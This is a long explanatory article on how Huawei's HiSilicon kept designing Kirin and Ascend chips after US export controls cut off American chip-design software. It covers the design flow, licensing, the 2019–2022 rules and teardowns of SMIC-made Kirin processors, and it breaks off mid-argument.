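# How Huawei's HiSilicon Kept Designing Chips Under US Restrictions on Design Software

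## What software does a chip designer need, and where did HiSilicon get it?

HiSilicon is the chip-design arm of Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment and smartphones. Huawei set it up in 2004, and its best-known products are Kirin smartphone processors and Ascend AI accelerators for data centres. HiSilicon owns no chip factory, so it pays a foundry, a company that manufactures other firms' designs. Until 2020 its main foundry was TSMC of Taiwan. Engineers use electronic design automation (EDA) software to design a chip, check it and prepare it for manufacture. HiSilicon licensed its main EDA tools from American companies until the US government cut off the supply in 2019 and 2020. New Kirin and Ascend chips have appeared since, but no public document lists the software used to design them. Any account of how HiSilicon designed them therefore has to be pieced together from records,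 Huawei's own claims and analysts' inferences.

HiSilicon was an experienced chip designer when it lost its suppliers. *US strikes at a Huawei prize*, a Reuters report published by the South China Morning Post in 2020, put its staff at 7,000 and described its Kirin processors as level with those of Apple and Qualcomm. HiSilicon accounted for 14% of TSMC's sales in 2019, up from 5% in 2017, according to IC Insights' *HiSilicon First China-Based Semi Supplier to be Ranked in Top-10* (2020). In the first quarter of 2020, it became the first company from mainland China among the world's ten largest chip suppliers, with sales of almost $2.7 billion. The ranking slightly overstates its position, because over 90% of the sales went to Huawei itself and part of the surge may have been stockpiling ahead of tighter US rules, as the South China Morning Post's *Huawei’s HiSilicon becomes first mainland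 Chinese chip company to enter top 10* pointed out. HiSilicon also had a newer line, Ascend. Huawei launched the Ascend 910, a chip mainly for training AI models, on 23 August 2019 and billed it as the most powerful AI processor in the world (Huawei, 2019).

### From written description to layout

In March 2015, the American EDA vendor Synopsys announced that HiSilicon had finished designing a chip for TSMC's 16 nm process (Synopsys, 2015). "16 nm" is a nominal label for a generation of manufacturing, called a node. The chip had more than 50 million instances, which are placed copies of ready-made circuits such as logic gates. It included four clusters of Arm processor cores, each with 1.6 million instances. That is too many to place by hand, so one cluster is a useful example of what the design software does.

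A chip design begins as text. Engineers use a language such as Verilog to describe what each block of the chip does with its data on each tick of the clock. This text is called the register-transfer level (RTL) description. It may include IP cores, which are circuit blocks that the designer licenses from another company.

The next step is simulation. The engineers give the simulator the RTL and testbenches, which are programs that feed the block inputs and compare its outputs with the right answers, and get back a list of passes and failures. *InCoder-32B* (2026), a paper on a code-writing model, describes a version of this step and the following one built entirely from free tools, so the software for the early part of the flow is not scarce, at least for small designs. An ordinary computer simulates a whole phone processor far too slowly to start an operating system on it, so designers load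 the design into an emulator, a cabinet of special hardware that imitates the circuit, and run real software there. The *2019 annual report* of Cadence, a second American vendor, says its customers usually use simulation and formal verification (mathematical proof that a block obeys a stated rule) for the parts, then emulation for the more complete chip.

Logic synthesis turns the RTL into gates. According to *AutoEDA* (2025), the program first translates the text into an abstract network of simple logic operations, then reshapes the network to shorten its longest chains, and finally maps it onto standard cells, the small ready-made circuits in a library that the foundry provides. The result is a netlist, which lists the gates and the connections between them. A netlist in TSMC's 16 nm cells is specific to that process, so moving the design to another foundry means at least rerunning synthesis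 and every later step.

Placement and routing turn the netlist into a physical layout. *OpenLayout* (2026) divides the work into five steps. Floorplanning assigns regions of the chip to large blocks and fixes the positions of the pins. Power planning lays out the grid of supply wires. Placement gives every cell a legal position, with connected cells close together. Clock tree synthesis builds the branching network that brings the clock signal to all registers at nearly the same moment. Routing then draws the remaining wires through the metal layers. Engineers repeat these steps many times because a poor floorplan leads to poor placement, and crowded placement leaves no room for the wires.

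The wires have real lengths only after routing, and on an advanced chip they account for much of the delay. An extraction program computes the resistance and capacitance of each wire from the routed layout and the foundry's data on its materials. If a plain wire has resistance r and capacitance c per unit of length, a signal takes roughly rcL²/2 to travel a length L, so doubling the length quadruples the delay.

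Signoff is the last set of checks before manufacture. For timing, the program takes the extracted wires and the foundry's cell data and works out, for each path from one register to the next,

slack = T − (t_register + t_gates + t_wires + t_setup)

where T is the clock period, the next three terms are the delays along the path, and t_setup is the short time for which data must hold still before the next tick (small differences in the clock's arrival come on top). Negative slack anywhere means that the chip fails at that speed. At 2.6 GHz, the speed of a HiSilicon network processor of 2014, T is about 385 trillionths of a second. Power signoff computes whether the supply voltage sags too far in busy regions and whether the current will wear out any wire. Two further programs check the layout itself. Design-rule checking (DRC) compares every shape and gap with what the factory can print, and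 layout-versus-schematic checking (LVS) reads the circuit back out of the drawn shapes and compares it with the netlist. *Bringing Chip Tapeout Into University Education* (2026) adds equivalence checking, which tests whether the logic still computes the same function after all the optimisation. What comes out of signoff is a list of violations, and engineers repair the late ones with small local edits, because a large change would mean repeating the steps before.

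When the errors on the list have been fixed or waived, the designer tapes out, which means sending the finished layout to the foundry as a file of geometric shapes. The foundry uses the file to make masks, the stencils through which it prints each layer of the chip. A misplaced wire is repeated in every copy and can't be patched later like a software bug. It may not show until engineers test the first samples weeks or months later. Fixing it then requires at least some new masks and another run through the factory, which delays the launch. For this reason, *Shift-Left Techniques in Electronic Design Automation* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) treats recent EDA development as an effort to find faults at earlier steps. The same risk makes a designer with much to lose hesitate to trust an unproven signoff tool, even one that is right nearly all the time.

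### The process design kit

The cell libraries, material data and design rules mentioned above all come from the foundry, which delivers most of them in a process design kit (PDK), a set of files that describes one manufacturing process in a form that design software can read. *From GDSII to Wafer* (2026), a paper on making quantum chips that borrows the idea from ordinary ones, calls the kit the core "contract" between designer and factory. The paper lists files on the thickness and electrical properties of each layer, the geometric rules in machine-readable form, and a library of ready-drawn components. A full kit also has models of how the transistors behave. *Quantum Chip Paradigm Framework* (2026) credits PDKs, which emerged in the 1990s, with making companies like HiSilicon possible, because a designer with a reliable description of the process no longer had to control a factory.

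A PDK works only with particular tools, though, because tools read different file formats and the foundry decides which programs to support. Even a new layout checker with excellent algorithms is useless at a given node if nobody has written that foundry's rules in its format. Where the files exist, one tool can replace another. *Using Open Source EDA Tools in ASICs for HEP* (2025) compares designs for high-energy physics chips taken through a free flow and a Cadence flow. The free flow's layout checks ran on rule files from the PDK. But only the commercial flow offered simulation with accurate delays, and both flows targeted a 50 MHz clock, about a fiftieth of the speed of HiSilicon's network processor.

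When a foundry introduces a new process, it has to work with tool vendors and chip designers to update the design software. The move to 16 nm brought the FinFET, a transistor with a raised fin in place of a flat channel, and double patterning, in which the foundry splits one dense layer across two masks. Placement software had to align cells with the grid of fins, and extraction and timing software needed new models. The foundry knows what its machines can print, the tool vendor turns that into working code, and the designer supplies large, real circuits that expose faults in both the process and the software. Arm (2013) described making its first Cortex-A57 test chip on TSMC's 16 nm process, with Cadence tools, as joint tuning of process, circuit blocks and software. The foundry also certifies the tools used for signoff, the final checks before manufacturing. This continues at the newest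 nodes, and Synopsys (2025) announced certified flows for SF2P, one of Samsung's 2 nm-class processes.

### What HiSilicon had bought

HiSilicon took part in this early work as a leading customer. In December 2014 Cadence (2014) announced that HiSilicon had used its tools to design the 32-core network processor already mentioned, the first production 16 nm FinFET system-on-chip. HiSilicon also agreed to work with Cadence on the design flow for 10 nm and 7 nm. In the Synopsys announcement three months later, a HiSilicon director, Yu Lin, said the company had chosen Synopsys' platform "for all of our FinFET implementation". The same director had praised Cadence in the December release. The two announcements are hard to reconcile if taken literally. Most likely, HiSilicon ran both vendors' suites side by side and each vendor presented its own share in the best light. In January 2016 Cadence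 (2016) reported that HiSilicon had chosen its Innovus tool for signal-processor designs at 28 nm and on FinFET nodes, and that the tool had made a design 20% smaller than HiSilicon's previous software had.

The announcements from 2014 to 2016 cover almost the whole flow, mostly twice over:

| Step | Synopsys tool | Cadence tool |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | none named | Incisive |
| Logic synthesis | Design Compiler Graphical | none named |
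| Placement and routing | IC Compiler | Encounter, later Innovus |
| Extraction | StarRC | Quantus QRC |
| Timing signoff | PrimeTime ADV | Tempus |
| Power signoff | none named | Voltus |
| Layout checks | IC Validator | Physical Verification System |

PrimeTime is the entry with the broadest commitment behind it. Synopsys (2014) quoted HiSilicon as having chosen it for all projects, at various nodes.

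There is little evidence of what HiSilicon used from the third large vendor, Mentor Graphics (now Siemens EDA). *HiSilicon adopts Mentor's Veloce hardware emulator* (2009) records the purchase of an emulator for checking whole chips. Mentor also makes Calibre, a widely used layout checker, and Siemens has named the Chinese firm Enflame as a user of it for a 12 nm AI chip. HiSilicon may well have used Calibre too, but this is a guess.

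All of this comes from the vendors' press releases, which don't give the number of licences or cover any software HiSilicon wrote for itself. They do show that HiSilicon's engineers had years of practice with two complete American tool suites, and that one of the vendors had agreed to work with them on preparing for 7 nm.

### Term licences, perpetual licences and keys

EDA vendors mostly rent their software. Cadence's report for 2019 describes term licences, generally lasting two to three years, that include every update in that period. Cadence sold a small portion of its software under perpetual licences, which let the customer use a version indefinitely but give no right to new technology. It sold or leased its emulators, which are hardware. Synopsys' *Financial Supplement Q4 FY2019* (2019) reports that its average renewable licence ran for about 2.7 years and that time-based products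 brought in $2.2 billion of its $3.4 billion in revenue.

The vendor enforces the licence term with a key, normally a small signed file on a server in the customer's own network. The file lists the tools, the number of copies that may run at once and the expiry date. Each tool checks the key on that server when it starts, and after the expiry date it no longer runs. Until then, the tools still run even if the vendor stops doing business with the customer.

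Technical support and software updates stop at once. Customers like HiSilicon constantly talk to the vendor's engineers about crashes, wrong results and features that a new node requires. Updates matter even more, since Cadence presents them as the way customers keep access to its technology as their designs move to more advanced nodes. A copy without updates still works for the processes it already supports, but it becomes inadequate when the foundry introduces a process with new rules or revises a process design kit (PDK) so that only a later version of the software can read it.

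HiSilicon's contracts are not public. If it had signed a Synopsys licence of average length just before the first US restrictions in May 2019, the licence key would have expired around the beginning of 2022.

### Three vendors

In November 2019 Stewart Randall, who runs the electronics practice at Intralink, a consultancy that helps Western technology firms sell in East Asia, saw no local alternative to the three vendors' software for the main design work. Randall estimated in TechNode that the three made around 95% of EDA sales in China and 60 to 70% worldwide, with Synopsys alone making more than a third of worldwide sales. Randall had yet to meet a Chinese chip-design company that did not use a Synopsys or Cadence flow. Mentor had a German owner by then but was still based in the United States, so buying from it would not have avoided US restrictions.

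The later figures have changed less than one might expect after six years of Chinese investment. Randall, writing again in TechNode (2025) that July, estimated about 80% in China and about 70% worldwide, and now recalled the 2019 figure as "over 90%". Tom's Hardware's *Chinese university builds 3D chip design tool tailored to Huawei's ‘LogicFolding’ architecture* (2026) cites EE Times China for worldwide shares of 31% for Synopsys, 30% for Cadence and 13% for Siemens EDA, and a combined share of more than 80% in China.

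These numbers are rough. The 95% is one practitioner's figure, and the drop to 80% could be anywhere from 10 to 15 points because Randall's two recollections differ. The numbers also measure sales, and Randall reports that pirated tools are common among purely domestic Chinese firms, so the American share of actual use may well be higher. Company accounts give a similar picture of the market's size. The *Segment Disclosure* in Synopsys' annual report shows revenue from China of $855 million in the year to October 2023, $990 million the year after and $814 million in 2025. Chinese tool makers have gained ground, mostly in analogue design and at older nodes.

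In 2019 HiSilicon depended almost completely on the big three vendors of design software, and they also depended on Huawei's business. On 22 May, days after the US government put Huawei on its Entity List of parties to whom exports need a licence, Synopsys (2019) widened the range of its revenue forecast for the year and gave the listings as the reason. Three months later, at the launch of the Ascend 910, Huawei's rotating chairman Eric Xu said that Synopsys and Cadence could no longer work with the company. He added that "there will always be alternative companies" (Barrett, 2019, *Huawei Launches New A.I. Chip As Company Enters ‘Battle Mode’ To Survive*). By Randall's figures, all the vendors outside the big three together made about 5% of Chinese sales.

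## What did the US rules cut off, and when?

HiSilicon lost its suppliers in steps between May 2019 and September 2020. The US government first stopped American vendors from sending it design software, and a year later also stopped foreign foundries from making its chips. The two measures are easy to confuse because the second also refers to design software, but their effects differ. A chip designer that stops getting updates can still use the tools it has installed, but it has no chips to sell if no foundry will make them.

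### The Entity List, May 2019

*Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019) put Huawei and 68 of its foreign affiliates on the Entity List from 16 May 2019. The list includes HiSilicon Technologies of Shenzhen by name, along with HiSilicon companies in Wuhan and Suzhou. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, based the listing mainly on a US indictment that accused Huawei of breaking sanctions on Iran, and cited no concerns about chip design.

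From that day, anyone who wanted to send a listed company an item subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) needed a licence, and the Bureau would presume against granting one. The EAR are the US rules on exports of commercial and dual-use goods, including software and technical data. They generally cover every item of US origin, wherever in the world it is, and foreign items with enough controlled American content. The only grace clause covered shipments already aboard a carrier on 16 May. A hardware emulator already at sea could therefore still be delivered, but any update that HiSilicon had not yet downloaded now needed a licence.

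On 17 May, Synopsys and Cadence could not send HiSilicon new tools, new versions or bug fixes. In theory, they could still offer some help. That August, the Bureau explained in the Federal Register (2019) that the listing does not restrict a service as such, provided that no controlled software, technology or goods are transferred. A vendor's engineer could perhaps have talked through a crash using public information but could not have sent the corrected program, so such support would be of little use to a designer at an advanced node.

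HiSilicon could keep using design software already installed on its own servers, because the listing restricts exports, re-exports and transfers, and running an installed program is none of these. TSMC could also keep making HiSilicon's phone processors. The foreign direct product rule, which extends US export control to certain items made abroad with US technology or software, already existed in 2019. But whether it applied depended on the type of technology, the type of product and the destination country, and HiSilicon's phone processors fell outside it.

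Eric Xu's remark about Synopsys and Cadence at the Ascend 910 launch closely matches this legal position. He was talking about supply and support, and did not say whether HiSilicon kept using the American software it already had. The rules still allowed TSMC to make the Ascend 910.

### The temporary licences

Four days after the listing, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Temporary General License* (2019) allowed four activities to resume for 90 days: maintaining existing networks, supporting Huawei phones already on the market, telling Huawei about security flaws, and working with it on 5G standards. Wilbur Ross, then Commerce Secretary, said in *Department of Commerce Issues Limited Exemptions on Huawei Products* (2019) that the license gave telecoms operators "time to make other arrangements". He was thinking of rural broadband networks and phone users.

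The list of permitted activities did not include chip-design software. American companies could send security patches for Huawei phones with Kirin processors, but Synopsys could not patch the software used in designing those processors.

The Bureau of Industry and Security renewed the licence several times and also narrowed it. In August 2019, when it listed 46 more Huawei affiliates, the Bureau dropped the clause on 5G standards and limited software updates to those that added no new functions. It also gave chip-production equipment as an example of what the licence did not cover. The Bureau's *Temporary General License* (2020) extended the licence for the last time, to 13 August 2020. None of these versions restored anything HiSilicon's design teams had lost in May 2019.

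### The foreign direct product rule, May 2020

The Bureau's next rule took effect on 15 May 2020 and dealt with the chips. The text in the Federal Register (2020) attaches a footnote to the Entity List entries for Huawei and its affiliates. Under the footnote, a supplier outside the United States needs a licence if it knows that an item is going to one of them and the item meets either of two descriptions:

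(a) Huawei or a listed affiliate produced or developed the item, and the item is the direct product of certain US technology or software.

(b) A factory outside the United States made the item from a Huawei design, and the factory or a major piece of its equipment is the direct product of certain US technology or software.

For (a), the Bureau's example was a chip design made with EDA software. Such a design is subject to US rules even if every engineer who worked on it was in Shenzhen. *BIS Expands Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule With Regard to Huawei* (Capobianco, Dukic and colleagues, 2020), a lawyers' summary from the day of the announcement, gave HiSilicon as the example of an affiliate whose designs the rule covered. For (b), "major" equipment means anything essential to production, including the machines that test the finished chips.

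The rule covered chips that HiSilicon designed with tools it already had. Part (a) depends on which software the designer used, not on when or how the designer got it. A copy of PrimeTime that HiSilicon bought legally in 2015 was still American software in 2020, so a design made with it was a direct product of American software. Part (b) applies regardless of the design tools. The Bureau wrote that it applies to a Huawei design "whether or not such design is subject to the EAR". A chip that HiSilicon designed entirely with Chinese software would still have needed a licence if the foundry made it on American machines.

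Little changed for the software vendors the day after, because they were already cut off from HiSilicon. HiSilicon could still run its design tools and finish layouts. The foundries were affected most. TSMC could finish chips for HiSilicon that had entered production before 15 May and deliver them until 14 September, but it needed a licence to deliver any it started later. It could still make processors for another chip company to sell to Huawei.

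### The extension of August 2020

That last possibility mattered to Huawei. In March 2020, when tighter rules were under discussion, Xu had said Huawei could buy phone chips from Samsung, MediaTek or China's Unisoc if it could not make its own. Commenters on the May rule pointed out such workarounds, and the Bureau also worried that these workarounds put American suppliers, who did need licences, at a disadvantage.

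The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020), in force from 17 August, extended the prohibition to items not designed specifically by or for Huawei (Cleary Trade Watch, *BIS Further Tightens Export Restrictions on Huawei*, 2020). It covered foreign-made items that would go into any part or equipment that Huawei makes, buys or orders, and any transaction in which Huawei takes part, for instance as buyer or end user. A note added that unfinished wafers also count.

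One of the Bureau's reasons was to stop Huawei from getting its own chipsets made using "a foundry's semiconductor design rules" that the foundry had produced with US technology or software. These rules are part of the process design kit (PDK). Under the May text, a foundry could argue that its PDK was its own work and so not an item that Huawei had developed. From August, a PDK made with the listed kinds of US software appears to need a licence if HiSilicon will use it to develop a chip. HiSilicon could keep its old tools and PDKs, but a foundry could not lawfully update the PDKs without a licence.

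The Bureau turned down most requests to soften the rule. An industry association wanted an exemption for analogue and radio chips made on older processes such as 28, 65 and 130 nm, but the Bureau answered that it wanted to review every transaction. Another commenter argued that if the aim was to stop Huawei from designing its own chips, Washington should let American companies sell it ordinary ones. The Bureau kept its presumption of denial, except that it would judge case by case applications for items that could support only 4G or older telecoms equipment.

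The table shows how the two versions apply to chips bound for Huawei. "US-derived" means that the factory's essential equipment is a direct product of the listed US technology or software.

| Chip on its way to Huawei | From 15 May 2020 | From 17 August 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| HiSilicon design, US tools, US-derived equipment | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| HiSilicon design, no US tools, US-derived equipment | Licence needed | Licence needed |
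| Another company's design, US-derived equipment | Not covered | Licence needed |
| HiSilicon design, US tools, no US-derived equipment | Design covered, chip open to argument | Design covered, chip open to argument |
| HiSilicon design, no US technology in tools or factory | Not covered | Not covered |

The dispute in the fourth row is over whether a finished chip, as well as its design, counts as a direct product of the design software. This made no practical difference in 2020, since no foundry able to make an advanced phone processor is known to have worked without US-derived equipment. The second row matters more for judging the software controls, because TSMC would still have needed a licence to supply Huawei even if Huawei had replaced every American design tool by the summer of 2020. The rule's design-software provision could make a legal difference only at a factory that had already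 removed American technology.

### One Kirin layout, two foundries

Suppose HiSilicon finished the layout of a new Kirin processor on 15 June 2020, using Synopsys tools whose licence keys had not yet expired. Under part (a), the layout is subject to the EAR as soon as it exists, because HiSilicon developed it and it is a direct product of US software.

HiSilicon sends the file to TSMC, which makes the masks and is ready to start production in July. The restriction applies to items on their way to Huawei, so the difficulty is mainly with delivering the finished wafers, not with sending the layout to TSMC. Part (b) applies because TSMC knows who the customer is, the design is HiSilicon's, and the factory relies on US-derived equipment. TSMC therefore can't deliver the wafers without a licence, which the Bureau presumes it will refuse.

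The May rule's grace period doesn't cover this chip, because it applies only to chips whose production began before 15 May, a month before this layout was finished. The August rule has its own grace clause for production begun before 17 August, but that clause applies only to the changes the August rule made. It doesn't exempt wafers started in July, because a chip of HiSilicon's own design already needed a licence under the May rule.

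TSMC could have finished and shipped an earlier Kirin that was already in production on 14 May, as long as it did so by 14 September, 122 days after the rule started. One commenter had asked for six months, as a more realistic production cycle. The Bureau refused, saying that it had worked out the period with many producers and that no other producer had asked for more.

TSMC kept to these dates, telling investors in July 2020 that it had accepted no new orders from Huawei since 15 May and did not plan to ship to it after 14 September. In August Richard Yu, the head of Huawei's consumer business, said that production of its high-end Kirin chips would stop in mid-September and that the coming generation might be the last. HiSilicon still had its engineers and whatever software it could run, but it had lost TSMC, the manufacturer it had designed its best chips for.

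Suppose HiSilicon takes the same processor to SMIC, China's largest foundry. It first has to redo the layout with SMIC's PDK, and probably has to accept a larger or slower chip, since SMIC's processes were behind TSMC's. Suppose the new layout is ready at the end of 2020, after the grace periods have ended. SMIC's factory also has American machines, so part (b) applies again. The rule covers a "transfer (in-country)" as well as an export, so on paper, a truckload of chips from Shanghai to Shenzhen needs the same American licence as an air shipment from Taiwan.

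TSMC sold much of its output to American companies, and breaking the US rule would have put those sales and its supply of machines at risk. Its deliveries to Huawei also crossed a border. SMIC depended on American machines too, but it sold mostly in China, and the Bureau would find it much harder to check deliveries between two Chinese companies. Delivering a Kirin chip made by SMIC after 2020 would still have broken the rule unless there was a licence or the production line used none of the listed US technology.

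### Design software for the next transistor, August 2022

The earlier measures applied to Huawei as a customer. In August 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security added a control that applies to China as a whole, covering software for designing chips with gate-all-around transistors (GAAFETs). In these transistors the gate surrounds the channel on every side, a structure manufacturers need at about 3 nm and below, where the FinFET reaches its limits. The 42 countries of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a forum for coordinating export controls, had agreed on the measure in December 2021, according to the Bureau's *Commerce Implements New Multilateral Controls* (2022).

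The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Certain 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions on Four Section 1758 Technologies* (2022) sets out the control, which is classified as 3D006 and took effect on 14 October 2022. It covers software "specially designed" for developing chips with any GAAFET structure. The software must also be specially designed either for taking a design from its register-transfer description to a finished layout file, or for optimising power or timing. The control applies whether or not the vendor ships the tool with a foundry's PDK.

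The term "specially designed" is hard to apply because the same placement tool usually handles both FinFETs and GAAFETs, with different files from the foundry. The Bureau conceded that vendors don't divide their software by type of chip, and that it can be hard to tell whether a given tool meets the definition. Two months before the control was due to start, the Bureau asked the industry which features make a tool particularly suited to GAAFET circuits.

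In their replies, the vendors asked for clarity more than they opposed the control. Export Compliance Daily's *Semiconductor Companies Seek Clarity on New BIS ECAD Software Control* (2022) reported that Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens jointly asked how the definition applied to software used for both GAAFET and other chips. Synopsys also wanted confirmation that design software could be exempt under two paragraphs of the definition, which roughly release items that serve uncontrolled products equally well. A generous reading would leave the vendors' main tools uncontrolled and cover only special GAAFET features, while under a strict reading a vendor might need a licence to sell its standard layout tool in China.

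An industry working group formed to respond to the control estimated that the three vendors had about 5,000 to 10,000 corporate customers worldwide, any of which might be affected. It also asked the government to consider software piracy when reviewing licence applications, because a pirated tool keeps all its capabilities while its user may ignore the licence rules. The vendors have a commercial interest in that argument, but piracy is a real weakness of any control on software.

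The new control changed little for HiSilicon, because the company already could not lawfully receive any American design tool and the Chinese foundry it could use was still making FinFETs. The control matters more to Chinese designers not on the Entity List. It would matter to Huawei only if a Chinese foundry became able to make gate-all-around transistors.

### The position in late 2026

The Entity List entry and the August 2020 product rule still appear to be in force in late 2026. Under the procedure in the 2019 listing, a committee of several departments can add a company by majority vote but can remove one only unanimously, and no vote removing Huawei is publicly known. An American vendor therefore still needs a licence to send HiSilicon a tool or an update, and a foundry with US-derived equipment needs one to deliver the chips HiSilicon designs.

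In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security changed several software classifications and introduced another foreign direct product rule, mainly covering chipmaking equipment for certain listed companies. It also amended the section on access information to make clear that a software key needs the same permission as the program it unlocks, with compliance due on 2 December 2024. A vendor can therefore hardly argue that renewing an old software licence is not an export. In May 2025 the Bureau issued guidance warning companies worldwide against using the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D without authorisation, saying the chips had probably been designed with US software or made with US-derived equipment.

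Chinese chip designers that are not on the Entity List have generally been able to license American tools for FinFET designs, apart from a suspension of several weeks in 2025. They may not pass those tools on to HiSilicon without a licence, because the rules also cover transfers of US software to listed companies inside China.

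## Which chips has HiSilicon designed since the cut-off?

Since TSMC stopped supplying it in September 2020, HiSilicon has designed at least five flagship phone processors for SMIC to make. It has also released three more Ascend AI accelerators, some of which contain TSMC silicon despite the cut-off. Huawei puts the total across all its markets at 381 chips in six years. For much of that time, Huawei did not tell the public which processors its phones used, so the record comes largely from laboratories that bought the phones and cut the chips open.

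### Kirin phone processors

The last flagship Kirin from TSMC was the Kirin 9000, a 5 nm chip for the Mate 40 phones of October 2020. Huawei then had to buy flagship processors from the American company Qualcomm, and export controls limited it to 4G versions, as Ahmad and Wagner (2026) of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis recount in *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*

In August 2023, Huawei put the Mate 60 Pro on sale while Gina Raimondo, the US Commerce Secretary, was visiting China. Its processor, the Kirin 9000S, was much more advanced than American officials had thought possible under the controls, according to Fortune (2024). SMIC had made the chip on N+2, the second generation of its 7 nm-class process. Some experts thought the phone was a one-off because they expected Huawei and its suppliers to struggle to make such chips in volume. In April 2024, Fortune (2024)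 reported that TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes electronics apart and sells the analysis, had found a newer version, the Kirin 9010, in Huawei's Pura 70.

In September 2025, Huawei named a current Kirin model for the first time in four years when it launched a folding phone with the Kirin 9020, as Cheng (2025) reported in *Huawei launches new tri-fold smartphone*. While Huawei was silent, the Mate 70 was rumoured to have a 5 nm "Kirin 9100". After the phone came out in late 2024, TechInsights opened it and found the 9020, made on the same 7 nm-class process as before.

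Official clock speeds became available in May 2026, when He Tingbo, the head of Huawei's semiconductor business, published *A Time Scaling Theory for Multi-Layer Electronic Systems* (He, 2026). She lists the top speed of the fastest processor core in one Kirin chip for each year from 2023. The table below combines her figures with the findings on who made each chip.

| Chip | First phone | Foundry and process | Top clock | Who established it |
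|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirin 9000 | Mate 40, 2020 | TSMC, 5 nm | 3.13 GHz | Huawei, at launch |
| Kirin 9000S | Mate 60 Pro, 2023 | SMIC N+2 | 2.6 GHz | Process: teardowns. Clock: Huawei |
| Kirin 9010 | Pura 70, 2024 | SMIC N+2 | not in Huawei's list | Process: teardowns |
| Kirin 9020 | Mate 70, 2024 | SMIC N+2 | 2.65 GHz | Process: teardowns. Clock: Huawei; SemiAnalysis gives 2.5 |
| Kirin 9030 Pro | Mate 80 series, 2025 | SMIC N+3 | 2.75 GHz | Process: two laboratories. Clock: Huawei and SemiAnalysis |
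| Kirin 9050 Pro | Mate XT 2, 2026 | SMIC N+3 and N+2, on two stacked dies | 3.1 GHz | Process: one teardown, unconfirmed. Clock: Huawei only |

HiSilicon's top clock speed fell by about a sixth when it moved from TSMC to SMIC, and took six years to recover. He Tingbo writes that the frequency "returns to 3.1 GHz" this year. In the timing check described earlier, a core at 2.75 GHz has about 364 trillionths of a second for its slowest path, and one at 3.1 GHz has about 323. The design software has to find and repair every path that exceeds the shorter limit.

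The last entry in He Tingbo's list is less certain. She gives 3.1 GHz for a "Kirin 2026", which she described in May as existing silicon and which Chinese reports identify as the 9050 Pro. Her figure of 2.75 GHz for the Kirin 9030 matches a benchmark listing that Notebookcheck found before the Mate 80 launch, so there is no particular reason to distrust the later figure. However, chips do not always sustain their rated speeds. SemiAnalysis compared test results for the 9030 Pro and found that its medium and small cores failed to hold their rated maximum.

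When Huawei presented the Mate 90 series on 1 October 2026, only the Pro Max and the more exclusive versions had the newest design, the 9050 Pro. The Mate 90 kept the 9030 and the Mate 90 Pro had a Kirin 9035, according to Chu (2026) in *Chinese tech giant Huawei unveils Mate 90 series smartphones*.

### Taking the Kirin 9030 apart

The Kirin 9030 is the best-documented chip on the list. When it appeared in the Mate 80 series in late 2025, observers disagreed over whether it was a 5 nm chip, a 6 nm chip or an improved N+2 chip, and SMIC had published no roadmap that could settle the question. TechInsights measured the chip's structures and identified a new process, N+3, which it described as a "scaled extension" of the earlier N+2 process, according to Reuters' *Huawei's latest handset uses improved China-made chip, report shows* (2025). TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow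 Analysis* adds that N+3 remains significantly less scaled than the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung.

That verdict, based on measured dimensions, is more sober than the one in TechInsights' *Huawei Mate 80 Pro Max Teardown Confirms Kirin 9030 Pro on SMIC* (2025), which describes N+3 as "approaching 5nm-class technology" in performance. It also deserves more weight, because the TechInsights piece is an announcement meant to attract subscribers.

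SemiAnalysis published its own teardown in June 2026. Its team photographed the bare chip, marked out the functional blocks and compared their areas with those in another analyst's photograph of the Kirin 9020. They then cut thin slices through the processor cores and the memory, and imaged them with an electron microscope. For comparison, they did the same to the MediaTek Helio G99, a budget phone chip that TSMC makes on N6, its late 7 nm-class process. One slice meant for the graphics logic showed an odd pattern of transistors, and an X-ray analysis of the materials revealed that the team had cut into a neighbouring memory block instead.

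The headline figure was the minimum metal pitch, the distance from one wire to the next on the densest wiring layer. It is 32.5 nm on N+3 and 36 nm on the Intel laptop chips then shipping on 18A, that company's newest process. Ahmad and Wagner call their own headline true but cherry-picked, because that layer holds only short wires inside the standard cells, and a chip's useful density depends on all its layers. SMIC has no extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print finer lines in one pass, so it appears to use quadruple patterning. This method prints a coarse pattern, then twice forms new lines along the edges of the old ones, producing four lines for each one printed. The extra steps make the wires expensive to produce, and each adds another chance of misalignment.

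By the usual measure of logic density, a weighted average of how many transistors fit in a simple gate and in a register, N+3 reaches 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre and TSMC's N6 reaches 107.7 million. Huawei's own figure for the 9030 Pro is 155 million, which looks like a contradiction but comes from a different formula. He Tingbo divides two transistors by the smallest area that a pair can take up, which is the gate pitch (the distance from one transistor gate to the next) times the height of a standard cell. With the dimensions that SemiAnalysis measured, this gives

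2 / (57 nm × 228 nm) ≈ 154 million per mm²

The result, based on an outside laboratory's microscope measurements, is within 1% of Huawei's number, so the laboratory and Huawei agree on the chip's basic dimensions. TechInsights and SemiAnalysis, which compete for customers, also agree on the process. The absolute sizes of the smallest features are less certain because they come from a handful of slices.

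#### What the teardown reveals about the design work

A cross-section shows how much physical design HiSilicon must have done, though not which program placed the cells. The chip's four medium-sized processor cores have almost the same architecture as those in the Kirin 9020, but each takes up about 22% less area, mostly because the process is denser and partly because of the layout. The graphics processor has six compute units instead of four, and they have a new shape. HiSilicon also rebuilt the large shared cache out of differently sized memory blocks. All this required a new layout for N+3, with synthesis, placement, routing and signoff on a process that customers first saw in late 2025, six and a half years after the American vendors lost the right to send HiSilicon updates.

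HiSilicon also could not have treated N+3 as N+2 with smaller dimensions. On N+3, SMIC separates neighbouring cells with a single narrow break instead of a double one. This saves area but makes a transistor's behaviour depend more on what lies next to it. SMIC has to measure this effect and describe it in the process design kit (PDK), and the design software has to account for it. HiSilicon evidently had software that could do this well enough to produce a chip that works in volume.

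Ahmad and Wagner argue that the Kirin 9000S, 9010 and 9020 clearly show that Huawei already had domestic design tools and flows before the 9030. I don't think these chips are enough evidence for that conclusion.

The chips show that HiSilicon had design tools that worked with SMIC's processes. It could have designed the same chips using old American programs with new rule files from SMIC.

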